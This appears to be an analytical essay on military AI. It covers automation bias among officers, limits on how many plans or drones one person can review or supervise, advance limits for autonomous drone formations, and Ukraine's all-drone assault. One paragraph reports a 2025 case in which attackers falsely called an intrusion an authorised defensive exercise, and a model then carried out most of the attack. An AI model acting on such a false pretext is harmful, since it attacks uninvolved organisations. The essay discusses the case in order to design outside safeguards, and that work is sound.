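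An entirely false intelligence report nearly caused a clash with China during the 2026 war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that an analyst used AI to produce the report, which circulated across the American armed forces that spring. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, adds that the military was preparing to board the ship and had planes in the air before anyone discovered the error.

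Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but it isn't publicly known how the analyst used the AI or how the mistake came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from, with or without AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

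People also wrongly reject sound advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training officers to distrust software would therefore be a poor remedy for automation bias.

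Reliable software makes automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. One reason may be that checking feels like a waste of time after a few days of finding nothing wrong. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were sound. At that rate, an officer who checks twenty plans has a 54 percent chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them.

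The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. It also cites a finding that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when the software disagreed with them. An officer in the first month of a new staff job may also be more likely to change a judgment when the software disagrees.

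### Experiments with civilians and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice.

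In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI changed an estimated 20 percent of their answers after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident and that more knowledge corrects this. The rise is plausible, but the fall depends on few people because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer can also be the right choice. People changed more answers in the harder rounds, where advice is most useful and a wrong suggestion is hardest to detect.

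In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see that the advice was wrong by looking carefully at the picture.

| Group | Switched to the wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 95 percent confidence interval |
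|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 18.2% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Cadets | 8.3% | 4.4–12.1% |

These figures account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They probably understate the problem in both groups, because people whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had no right answer to change.

The study also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure doesn't measure how often cadets rejected good advice. The analysis seems to cover nearly every round with AI advice, including those in which a cadet had identified the aircraft correctly and simply agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and four in nine of these should have included AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds, and the analysis covers 516.

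Kahn and colleagues think military education explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, and more of them studied technical subjects. They also identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. An officer who knows the subject needs the machine less and is more likely to catch its errors.

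The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets could not use the description to judge whether the advice was right. Officers could likewise place undeserved trust in a planning tool because it scored well in an exercise that left out the weather.

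Identifying an aircraft is also much simpler than checking a plan. The evidence was in the picture, and there was one right answer. An officer checking the southern plan has more time, but the decisive fact, the condition of the northern formation, may not be on any screen.

### Anchoring at the Army War College

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first number or proposal they see. A draft plan can anchor a staff whether a person or a machine wrote it. The effect is probably strongest when the draft arrives before the staff has formed its own view, looks finished, and would take a lot of work to replace. Planning software can produce such a draft within seconds.

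Wilcox and Metcalf watched officers adopt a flawed machine-made plan on 18 July 2025, in a game for a theater army staff course at the U.S. Army War College. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of earlier experience. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked it for solutions. The team adopted Donovan's plan, which looked valid but ignored limits on resources.

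Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised they lacked the resources for the plan. Even then, one of them deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, student strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the tool's initial recommendation. But the scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the tool raised it, though the facilitator considered it an obvious part of the problem. The facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out ever since it became less prominent in the news.

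Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They don't report how long a team without the tool takes to find such a flaw, and thirty minutes may be normal. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so it matters whether a finding is about the officers or the model.

The model's weaknesses at least partly explain the faulty plan. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a game that May, Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about geography and retained little from earlier exchanges. The contract did not let the government pay to fix these problems, so the tool did not improve. An agent that used a calculator and a mapping program would avoid many of these errors. The aggressive first recommendation may also have been peculiar to that model.

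A better model won't remove officers' deference, because deference is a human tendency. If Lyell and Coiera are right, officers will defer more to a model that makes fewer mistakes. In the Taiwan case, the tool and the students both left out the island. A newer model might well mention it unprompted, and Wilcox and Metcalf's broader claim that such models cannot handle the unprecedented is disputed. But the students had no reason to notice the omission in the tool's answers, because they had made it themselves. Reviewers are least likely to catch the errors they share with the software.

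### Fourteen students against two

Instructors at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College compared an ordinary student staff with an AI-assisted one. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that 14 students took about five hours to analyse a mission by the standard method, while two students built and ran a set of AI agents in two hours. The standard method therefore took about 70 person-hours, compared with four for the AI-assisted staff.

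The AI team's briefing scored 60 percent for equivalence to the human one, and 90 percent without the slides that relied mainly on maps and diagrams. Its problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'. But the briefing lacked risk assessments because the two students' instructions to the agents had gaps.

The score measured resemblance to the other team's work, so an error both teams made would have raised it, and a better idea from the agents would have lowered it. With only one team of each kind, the difference may also reflect the particular students. The experiment compared finished products, so it did not show whether officers can find faults in what the agents write.

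The experiment's design suggests where officers could miss faults. One agent wrote the briefing from the other agents' summaries, without access to the original order, so an officer who read only the slides was at least two steps away from that order. A missing risk assessment is easy to notice if the format has a heading for it, but a missing implied task is not. The instructors acknowledge that a coherent text can also conceal disagreements about priorities that a human staff would have argued out. They expect human review to deal with this problem, but the experiment did not test whether it would.

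AI can also give reviewers more to read. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a two-week exercise at the same college in which 61 students played a division staff while software helped to play the corps above them. Intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but with the software they averaged 20. Some of the extra material was useful, but a warning about the northern formation is easier to miss in a 20-page summary than in a three-page one.

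One medical service officer ran the corps cell in that exercise, using the software to issue guidance on artillery and intelligence without being an expert in either. The instructors count this as a success, and for training it probably is. In a real headquarters, however, an officer without that expertise would gain the most from the software and be the least able to correct its mistakes.

Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found the same pattern among students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. Surveys and usage data showed that the students used a language model mostly for mission analysis and for subjects outside their own expertise. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. This was sensible, since the students knew that these models make things up and expected less from them in their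 own fields. But it means staffs will use the software most in the subjects where they are least able to check its output.

### Losing the skill to check

Officers learn to judge plans by making them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI support erodes what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to take in a whole situation at a glance. They think commanders develop this ability through practice and sustain it through experience. Wilcox and Pfaff argue that if planning is valuable mainly for what the staff learn from it, as Dwight Eisenhower thought, software that plans for them removes part of the benefit even when the plan is good.

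Both articles offer arguments, but neither measures a decline. The risk is probably greatest where the tool takes over a whole step, officers change jobs often, and exercises are rarely run without the tool. Some studies of today's staffs may also be too reassuring. The section chiefs of the 101st Airborne's 3rd Brigade, who caught wrong march times and made-up control measures, learned their trade before these tools existed, but their successors in ten years may not have.

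Officers' understanding of the current battle can fade much faster. A staff that has accepted six revisions in a night may no longer know why the reserve is behind the centre, in which case it can't tell whether that reason still holds after a seventh.

### How much one person can supervise

The 2007 limit of five vehicles per person and today's hundred can both be right, because the limit depends on how much attention each vehicle needs. If every vehicle needs $a$ minutes of attention in each period of $T$ minutes, one person can supervise at most

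$$n = \frac{T}{a}.$$

In research on human-robot interaction, "fan-out" means the maximum number of vehicles one operator can control. If each vehicle needs one minute of attention in every five, the fan-out is five. Better autonomy raises it by making interventions shorter and rarer, so it reaches a hundred when each vehicle needs only six seconds in every ten minutes.

The formula assumes the demands arrive one at a time, but in battle they bunch together. If jamming disrupts ten of the hundred vehicles at once and each needs three minutes of the operator's attention, the last one waits 27 minutes. An operator who is comfortable on a quiet day may therefore have far too many vehicles in battle, when they most need supervision.

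Besides the difficulty of supervising many vehicles, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that people struggle to supervise systems that act faster than they can follow, or so slowly that their attention drifts. Training can speed up practised reactions, but not deliberate reasoning. Devitt suggests that a log could skip the uneventful hours and direct a person's attention to changes and ambiguities. This would help with a slow patrol at sea, but in the corps, designers have to make the log flag forty minutes of silence instead of skipping it.

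A corps commander with three formations is far below any limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, but each formation may present a different problem, and the commander has to compare all three. Six seconds of attention may be enough to approve a drone's new route, but not to work out what silence in the north means for the reserve.

### A time budget for one reviewer

The same arithmetic applies to plans. If software issues $r$ plans an hour and a careful check takes $c$ minutes, one reviewer who does nothing else can check at most the share

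$$\frac{60}{r \times c}.$$

If the software revises the corps plan every ten minutes and a careful check takes twenty, the officer on duty can check three of the six plans produced each hour. At that rate, the officer would need 100 hours to check the output of a DASH tool that produced 300 plans for one problem.

Suppose also that one plan in ten has a serious flaw, and that an officer finds 80 percent of such flaws with a careful check and 30 percent with a ten-minute skim. These numbers are invented to compare three ways to spend the hour.

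| How the officer spends the hour | Plans approved or corrected | Serious flaws missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Checks three plans carefully, approves three unread | 6 | 0.36 |
| Skims all six | 6 | 0.42 |
| Has the software issue only three, checks all carefully | 3 | 0.06 |

Halving the output cuts missed flaws to a sixth of the number expected if the officer approved three plans unread. A second reviewer would have a similar effect, if the headquarters can spare one. Showing only the changes since the last version would also save time, but the officer would still need to reread the whole plan occasionally, because a small change can undermine a major assumption.

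The corps has time to carefully check the one plan that commits its reserve, because the reserve brigade can refuel and form up in the meantime. Checking every drone's change of task this way would take too long, so those decisions need a safeguard other than human approval.

### Remedies and what supports them

Wilcox and Metcalf want people to think a problem through before they consult the software. The cadet experiment offers only indirect evidence on this. Every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned a correct one. Because no group saw the advice first, the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer helped. The precaution is quick in any case. Before opening the recommendation, the corps commander can take two minutes to write down where the brigade should go and which fact would change that choice.

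The evidence for independent checks is stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users assess the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph on why the software recommends the south could therefore add to misplaced trust if it gives the officer nothing to verify.

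A second check is less useful when both checkers tend to miss the same flaws. If two officers each miss 20 percent of serious flaws for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 4 percent. If half of each officer's misses come from the same map, which wrongly shows the northern formation intact, and the other half are unrelated, about 11 percent of the flaws get past both. The same problem arises when one model checks a plan made by another model trained on similar data. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on shared models and nobody is left to recognise what those models miss.

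Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their own analysis with the AI's at fixed checkpoints, such as the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment. They have not tested whether this catches more errors. Showing the commander rival plans might also reduce anchoring on a single plan, provided that the plans differ in their assumptions. Three plans that differ only in their route south would mostly add reading time. It would be more useful to show the best plan if the northern formation survives and the best plan if it doesn't.

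*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints when risk passes a set threshold, together with decision logs that others can audit. This proposal is also untested. A log entry that reads "reviewed" shows only that someone clicked a button. Recording which assumption the officer checked, and the source used to check it, takes a minute longer but forces the officer to pick a specific assumption.

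Staffs can also practise without the tool. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend making the models fail in training, so that planners see the models' limits, and stopping use of them whenever a staff no longer understands its own plan. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that the Command and General Staff College teaches students the basics of planning before they speed it up with AI, but it does not report whether those students find more faults.

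An exercise could directly measure how well officers check machine-made plans. The organisers would plant faults in some of the plans, such as a march time that is an hour too short or a battalion that no longer exists, and count how many each staff finds in ten minutes and in twenty. Officers would also get some practice at catching software errors, which they rarely get when the software is reliable.

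## Setting limits in advance and stepping in during the fight

A staff can correct a faulty plan only if the forces carrying it out can receive the correction. Since jamming cut its radio link, the northern formation has been acting on whatever instructions the corps commander gave it beforehand. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. Even a working link can be dangerous to use, because constant communication will draw enemy attacks on the command post, according to an article in C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication.

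Commanders therefore have to set advance limits, which are bounds on area, time, targets, actions and resources, before autonomous forces act.

### From controlling to programming

David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan write in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reproduced on the website QOSHE, that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones knowing the enemy will jam or spoof the control link within minutes. Success, they write, therefore depends on how well the operators programmed the drones. Petraeus and Flanagan expect whole formations to work independently from launch, adapting to events within constraints set by a commander. So far this independence exists only in an early form, in individual drones that can find and strike targets.

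The commander's main task then moves from controlling machines in battle to programming them. The commander must define success precisely enough for a machine, list permitted and prohibited actions, and decide what the machine should do in unexpected situations. In one of the essay's examples, a commander authorises attacks on enemy armoured vehicles moving within a set corridor, but requires a human to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. After launch, commanders monitor the mission and, if they can still communicate with the machines, retask or abort it.

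Petraeus and Flanagan predict that a side waiting for human approval before acting will lose. They still want people to decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike serves political aims. But they warn that opposing autonomous systems could respond to each other within minutes and produce an exchange that no commander intended. Reserving escalation decisions for humans does not prevent this by itself, so limits set in advance would have to, for example by capping how many attacks a formation may make before it needs approval.

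### Limits for one night at the river

Air defence units already work under simple limits set in advance. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes applying these limits, the American military's three weapons control statuses, to autonomous weapons. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. The essay would allow the two looser statuses in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, where warships are easy to recognise, but would require a human to authorise each attack in central Tehran.

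A status is easy to remember and quick to transmit, but it covers only when to fire. A commander must also decide where a formation may go, how long its permission lasts and how much of the reserve it may use.

Suppose the corps commander wrote a fuller set of limits after the northern formation stalled at the river. Suppose also that the reserve brigade's uncrewed vehicles include sixty attack drones that can fight separately from its tanks. All the figures are invented.

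| Limit | Northern formation, 20:00 to 06:00 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy armour from crossing the river, so that the corps can use its reserve brigade elsewhere |
| Area | The northern sector, up to 4 km beyond the far bank |
| Duration | Attacks end at 06:00 unless the corps renews the order; scouting may continue |
| Permitted actions | Scout, relay signals, jam, change position, attack permitted targets |
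| Forbidden actions | Send ground vehicles across the river, destroy either bridge, lay mines |
| Target classes | Armoured fighting vehicles, artillery and bridging equipment that two kinds of sensor have confirmed; no people on foot and no civilian vehicles |
| Share of the reserve | Up to 12 of the 60 attack drones (20 percent), at most 4 in any hour; none of the tanks |
| Human approval | Any attack within 500 metres of the riverside hospital; any drones beyond the twelve |
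| Loss of contact | After five minutes of silence, attack only within 1 km of the river and use only the six reserve drones already waiting with the formation; send an aircraft toward headquarters at once and another every thirty minutes |
| Abort criteria | Stop attacking and pull back 5 km if fewer than a third of the platforms still work, if the position error exceeds 100 metres, or on a coded order |

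The formation's share of the reserve has to fit with what the other formations may take. If formation $i$ may call on a share $s_i$, and the commander wants to keep a share $h$ whatever happens, the limits must satisfy

$$\sum_i s_i \le 1-h.$$

If each of the three formations may take up to 20 percent of the corps's 60 drones, or 12 each, the corps always keeps at least 24. If each may take 40 percent, they could together claim 72 drones, more than the corps has, while each stayed within its own limit. The hourly cap makes feints less effective, because a formation needs more than two hours to use up its 12 drones.

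When contact fails, the formation's share drops to the six drones it already has, since it can't call for more and nobody can see how it uses them. It also has to wait until a column comes close to the water before attacking, whereas with a working link it may attack the column while it is assembling beyond the far bank.

### Operating without contact

*Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025) describes how a reconnaissance drone could continue its mission without a link to its operator. In its fictional case, jamming isolates the drones soon after launch. They then follow the key tasks from the commander's intent, which the unit has programmed into them as discrete instructions. Each drone visits the areas where planners expect important enemy systems, compares the camera picture with a ranked target list, and estimates the coordinates of any match without GPS. It then flies toward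 the place where it lost the link, and from there toward its operator, until it can transmit. The operator then assigns it the same intent or a new one.

According to Corbett, all the underlying techniques existed in July 2025, but no single military system combined them. He deliberately chose a task that doesn't require the drone to attack, although artillery would probably fire at the coordinates it brought back. Those coordinates would be out of date. If the drone needs ten minutes to regain contact, a column moving at 20 kilometres an hour will have travelled more than three kilometres.

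For the corps commander, though, even a late report from the north would be useful, and so would knowing that none had arrived. Suppose the commander puts the chance that the northern formation has survived at 80 percent, and that an aircraft from a surviving formation gets through 70 percent of the time, after a ten-minute flight. If the first aircraft fails to arrive, the chance of survival falls to 55 percent. If the second also fails to arrive, it falls to 26 percent, assuming that aircraft from a surviving formation get through or fail independently of each other. Forty minutes after the jamming began, the first aircraft is long overdue and the second is due in five minutes. A commander about to send the brigade on a three-hour march has time to wait for it.

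### Advance control directives

Devitt bases a method for setting such limits on medicine's advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would decide in advance what autonomous systems may do when people can't intervene, and would take responsibility for the result.

Most of the work comes before the commander signs the directive. The commander would run the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones until people could judge each decision. They would then set the system's options and the conditions that trigger them. The directive would describe the system's capabilities and the terrain and weather it can handle. It would also list the authorised missions, record the commander's goals and acceptable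 risks, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, and it would deliver a record of its actions once contact resumed.

Devitt also wants the directive to cover choices about inaction, such as whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat. The formation at the river may face a similar choice if civilians start crossing under fire, and the limits in the table do not cover it.

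Medical care directives are not an encouraging precedent. Devitt cites extensive evidence that they often have no link to the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and patients can't discuss every possibility. A counterargument is that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This removes one source of failure, but the enemy can still create a situation that nobody simulated.

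Misleading information can also invalidate a patient's advance directive, and Devitt applies the same test to commanders' directives. If nobody told the corps commander that the formation's sensors fail in fog, the commander did not really choose what happens at the river on a foggy night.

### SYNTHComm

Annett and Giordano, of the U.S. National Defense University, want human guidance to shape every step of a machine's decisions. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that a human veto just before a strike comes too late, because by then software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Their proposal, SYNTHComm, would translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights inside the software.

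They explain the idea with mathematics borrowed from signal processing. The function $A(f)$ describes an autonomous system's behaviour across frequencies $f$. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function $W(f)$ preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones, depending on priorities, risk and conditions. The result, $S(f)$, is the system's actual behaviour. At the river, keeping armour from crossing would be a slow component, and chasing a vehicle that has just appeared would be a fast one.

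This is closer to an analogy than a design. Annett and Giordano report no test and do not explain how to measure these frequencies in a formation's decisions or how to turn an order into weights. If staying within the sector is only a weight rather than a constraint, the formation will cross the boundary for a sufficiently valuable target. A commander should therefore set as constraints any limits that the software must never trade away, such as the twelve drones.

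*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), an earlier version, gives people more to do during the fight. It requires immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets, and field supervisors who can halt the system. It accepts the delay on the view that only human reasoning can assess proportionality and collateral risk. The newer version relies mainly on design and configuration, which suits a formation out of contact but leaves less chance to catch a mistake in the weights.

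### Enforcing limits while a system runs

Burak Oktenli, in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, proposes enforcing a formation's limits with a mechanism outside the AI model that checks each action before it happens. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers falsely described their operation to a model as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Because an outside check works independently of the model, it does not fail when false information like this defeats the model's internal safeguards.

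Under Oktenli's proposal, a system would pause before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrived in time. It could move or gather data on its own, but a strike near civilian infrastructure would need human approval.

In his August article on intermittent jamming, he argues that a system should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, but regain it only after good evidence has persisted, independent sources have confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. Otherwise the enemy could jam in short bursts to influence when a weapon may fire. The permission should also lapse if the target track or the software version changes before the attack.

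General research on AI agents contains stricter versions of this idea. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes that a system re-establish its authority from current conditions before every action. In *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), strong evidence on one requirement cannot compensate for a failure on another. Under that rule, a perfect identification of a tank would not make up for a position error of 300 metres.

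The rule that a system should stop when in doubt is harder to apply to physical machines. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that blocking a message leaves no physical trace, but a robot may already have dropped or hit something and then needs a way to recover. A drone that pauses over the river drains its battery, and the enemy may shoot it down.

An enemy who knows that jamming removes permissions may jam all the time. Oktenli replies that leaving full permissions in place under jamming "converts uncertainty into permission". He would have planners decide in advance which functions a weapon keeps, so that it could still navigate, track, or attack some target classes if several onboard sensors confirm the target. The river limits follow this approach, but jamming still halves the formation's share of the reserve drones and protects enemy columns more than a kilometre from the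 water. A commander who finds these restrictions too tight has to accept more unsupervised attacks.

### Monitoring, retasking, vetoing and recalling

While a link works, people can still step in, and each kind of intervention makes different demands on it.

| Intervention | Information | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Positions, losses, current tasks, and how close the formation is to its limits | Little for each report, but regular attention | Regular reports from the formation |
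| Retasking | The formation's condition, and what other sectors need or would lose | Minutes to decide, then however long the platforms take to move | Both directions, with confirmation that the formation has adopted the new task |
| Vetoing | The target, the reason for attacking it, and what is near it | Enough to decide before the attack becomes irreversible | Fast in both directions |
| Recalling | The platforms' positions and fuel, and what their departure exposes | The journey back | One short signal |

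A veto is the most demanding of these. It works only if

$$t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{order}} < t_{\text{strike}},$$

where the left side adds the time to report the target, decide and transmit the order, and the right side is the time left before the strike. On the once-a-minute link of Swarmer's software in Ukraine, an operator who needs two seconds to get a report and ten to decide may have to wait up to another sixty to transmit. A drone that chooses its target twenty seconds before impact would then escape the veto about 87 percent of the time. Oktenli argues that any action a system completes before a human can intervene is, in practice, an action without authority. A veto over such attacks therefore requires the drone to wait for permission, which means it can't attack at all when the link is down.

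Recall needs less communication, but it still needs some. A commander can guard against a recall order not getting through by having the formation attack only while it receives a renewal signal every few minutes. However, the enemy could then recall the corps's forces by jamming that signal.

Retasking is the intervention most relevant to a campaign. Before the link failed, the corps commander could have ordered the northern formation to give up the far bank and release its reserve drones to the south. That order requires knowledge of both sectors, which the formation lacks, but it uses very little bandwidth. When the link is poor, a headquarters should probably give such orders priority over live video of individual strikes.

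### How obedient formations can still fail

An enemy can make limits ineffective by deceiving a force's sensors. In a scenario from the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and sensors no longer recognise them as military targets. If this happened to the northern formation, it would obey every limit while the disguised tanks crossed the river. An extra rule could require it to report any large vehicle it can't identify, but after losing contact it could send those reports only by aircraft.

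Vague intent causes a different failure. The purpose in the table does not specify whether a single armoured car on the near bank counts as a crossing, so the formation might use all its reserve drones against one. A threshold of ten vehicles would be precise enough for a machine to apply, but an enemy who learned of it would stay below it by sending nine at a time.

Some limits also conflict. If the enemy builds a bridge 300 metres from the hospital after the link has failed, the formation cannot get the human approval it needs to attack the bridge. The commander has to rank the limits beforehand, and putting the hospital first means accepting that the river line may fall. Legislation could add conflicts. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would bar uncrewed weapons that lose communications from selecting and attacking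 targets that no operator had selected. It is unclear whether approving tanks as a class would count as selecting them. If not, the formation could not attack any tank that arrived after the jamming began.

Authorisations also become outdated. If there is a 10 percent chance each hour of a change that makes the limits wrong, the chance that they are still right is 73 percent after three hours and 35 percent after ten. A shorter duration reduces this risk but leaves the river without armed defence if jamming prevents a renewal.

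Repeated renewals can also loosen the limits. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this in finance, where firms gradually relax confirmation requirements until a system can take high-risk actions under rules meant for a cautious pilot project. A corps that raised its drone allowance from twelve to fifteen one night and to twenty the next could end up in the same position. Someone should therefore reapprove the whole set of limits from time to time, not only the latest change.

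The hardest failure to detect involves several formations that all obey their limits. Suppose the northern formation loses most of its platforms and pulls back five kilometres, as its abort criteria require. The central formation stays within its own area and does not cover the gap. The southern formation uses its share of the reserve drones to push deeper. The enemy then crosses the river and cuts the road that the brigade would have taken north, so the corps loses both the river line and its choice of where to send the brigade.

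Oktenli describes the same problem within one system, where each step looks harmless and checking steps one at a time misses their combined result. The corps also needs limits on combinations of actions, such as a rule that the central formation keeps two groups facing north whenever its neighbour stops communicating.

### What a human subordinate would do

A human officer with the same orders could ask before the operation what counts as a crossing, or object that six drones are too few. If the enemy column turned south overnight, the officer could see that holding the river no longer served its purpose and move to help elsewhere. Mission command depends on this kind of judgement. Petraeus and Flanagan compare programming a formation to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but concede that software needs more explicit limits and far more rigorous planning.

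Devitt similarly says that orders for machines have to spell out many more options and risks than orders for people, which leave room for interpretation. This detail can be harmful when events depart from the plan. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

A language model in the planning software could do some of the questioning by listing ambiguities in the limits before the operation and comparing later reports with the stated purpose. But the commander would still have to decide beforehand what the formation may do if it concludes, while out of contact, that the purpose no longer applies. At the river, the formation could reasonably be allowed to stop attacking and send an aircraft to report its conclusion, but not to leave the sector, because leaving would open the crossing if the conclusion were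 wrong.

Supporters of autonomous weapons think critics concentrate too much on the final moments of an attack. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a U.S. Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) argues that humans are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. He wants trained and certified staffs to use an employment checklist to set restrictions for each mission. His argument is strongest for a short mission in a place the staff knows well. It is weaker for the ten hours at the river, because much of what matters there happens after the last human decision.

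*Machines Under Command* adds that the public already trusts commanders to set weapons statuses for human forces, even though a wrong status can kill civilians. That is true, but a human crew under "weapons free" can still hold its fire when something looks wrong. Oktenli argues, more practically, that commanders will send autonomous systems forward with confidence only if they can limit what the systems do.

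Machines with an outside check may respect numerical limits better than people do. An ambitious officer limited to twelve drones might persuade headquarters to allow another, or take one without permission. The machines' reliability makes it reasonable to let the northern formation draw on up to twelve drones without asking. The table gives it none of the tanks, because a formation out of contact can't weigh the needs of the other two sectors.

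## Who allocated forces in Ukraine and in the 2026 Iran war

The formation at the river and its limits are hypothetical. In the wars in Ukraine and Iran, armed forces have given software narrower tasks, such as spotting vehicles in video, ranking targets and proposing which aircraft should attack them. Ukraine also directs many of its drone units through rewards instead of orders, by giving them equipment for confirmed hits.

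### The all-drone assault near Kharkiv

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, and held its infantry back until machines had done the fighting. The most detailed account, The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), draws on interviews with officers of the units involved. The brigade commander had asked several units whether they could organise such an assault within a week, and one officer who advised them did not expect it to work.

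The units launched about 30 machines. Some ground vehicles carried machine guns and others explosive charges. Large copters dropped munitions, and pilots flew smaller attack drones using video from the drones' cameras. Planners had fixed the routes, checkpoints and communication channels in advance. The units rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack.

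The assault lasted one or two hours. Each machine had its own pilot, and the pilots worked from different places and watched a shared video feed. Petraeus and Flanagan write in their QOSHE essay that the pilots sequenced their actions by hand and that the machines did not communicate with one another. The brigade's spokesman says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (2024) that the crews had to manage their radio frequencies meticulously because so many links were in use at once. Russian jamming brought down none of the machines, although one ground vehicle got stuck in the mud. Infantry then occupied the position and still held it two months later.

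Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, which could mean as many as three people per machine. The method kept infantry out of the most dangerous phase, but it needed many people to control the machines. The evidence comes almost entirely from the brigade, and even the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relied on the brigade's spokesman.

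People, not software, allocated the forces in this attack. The brigade commander chose the mission, planners gave each machine its part, and pilots handled the timing. The action was also tactical, since one brigade attacked one position. The spokesman said the brigade also wanted to learn how the Russians would respond. A program that scored only destroyed positions would have given that information no value.

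### Delta and the shared picture

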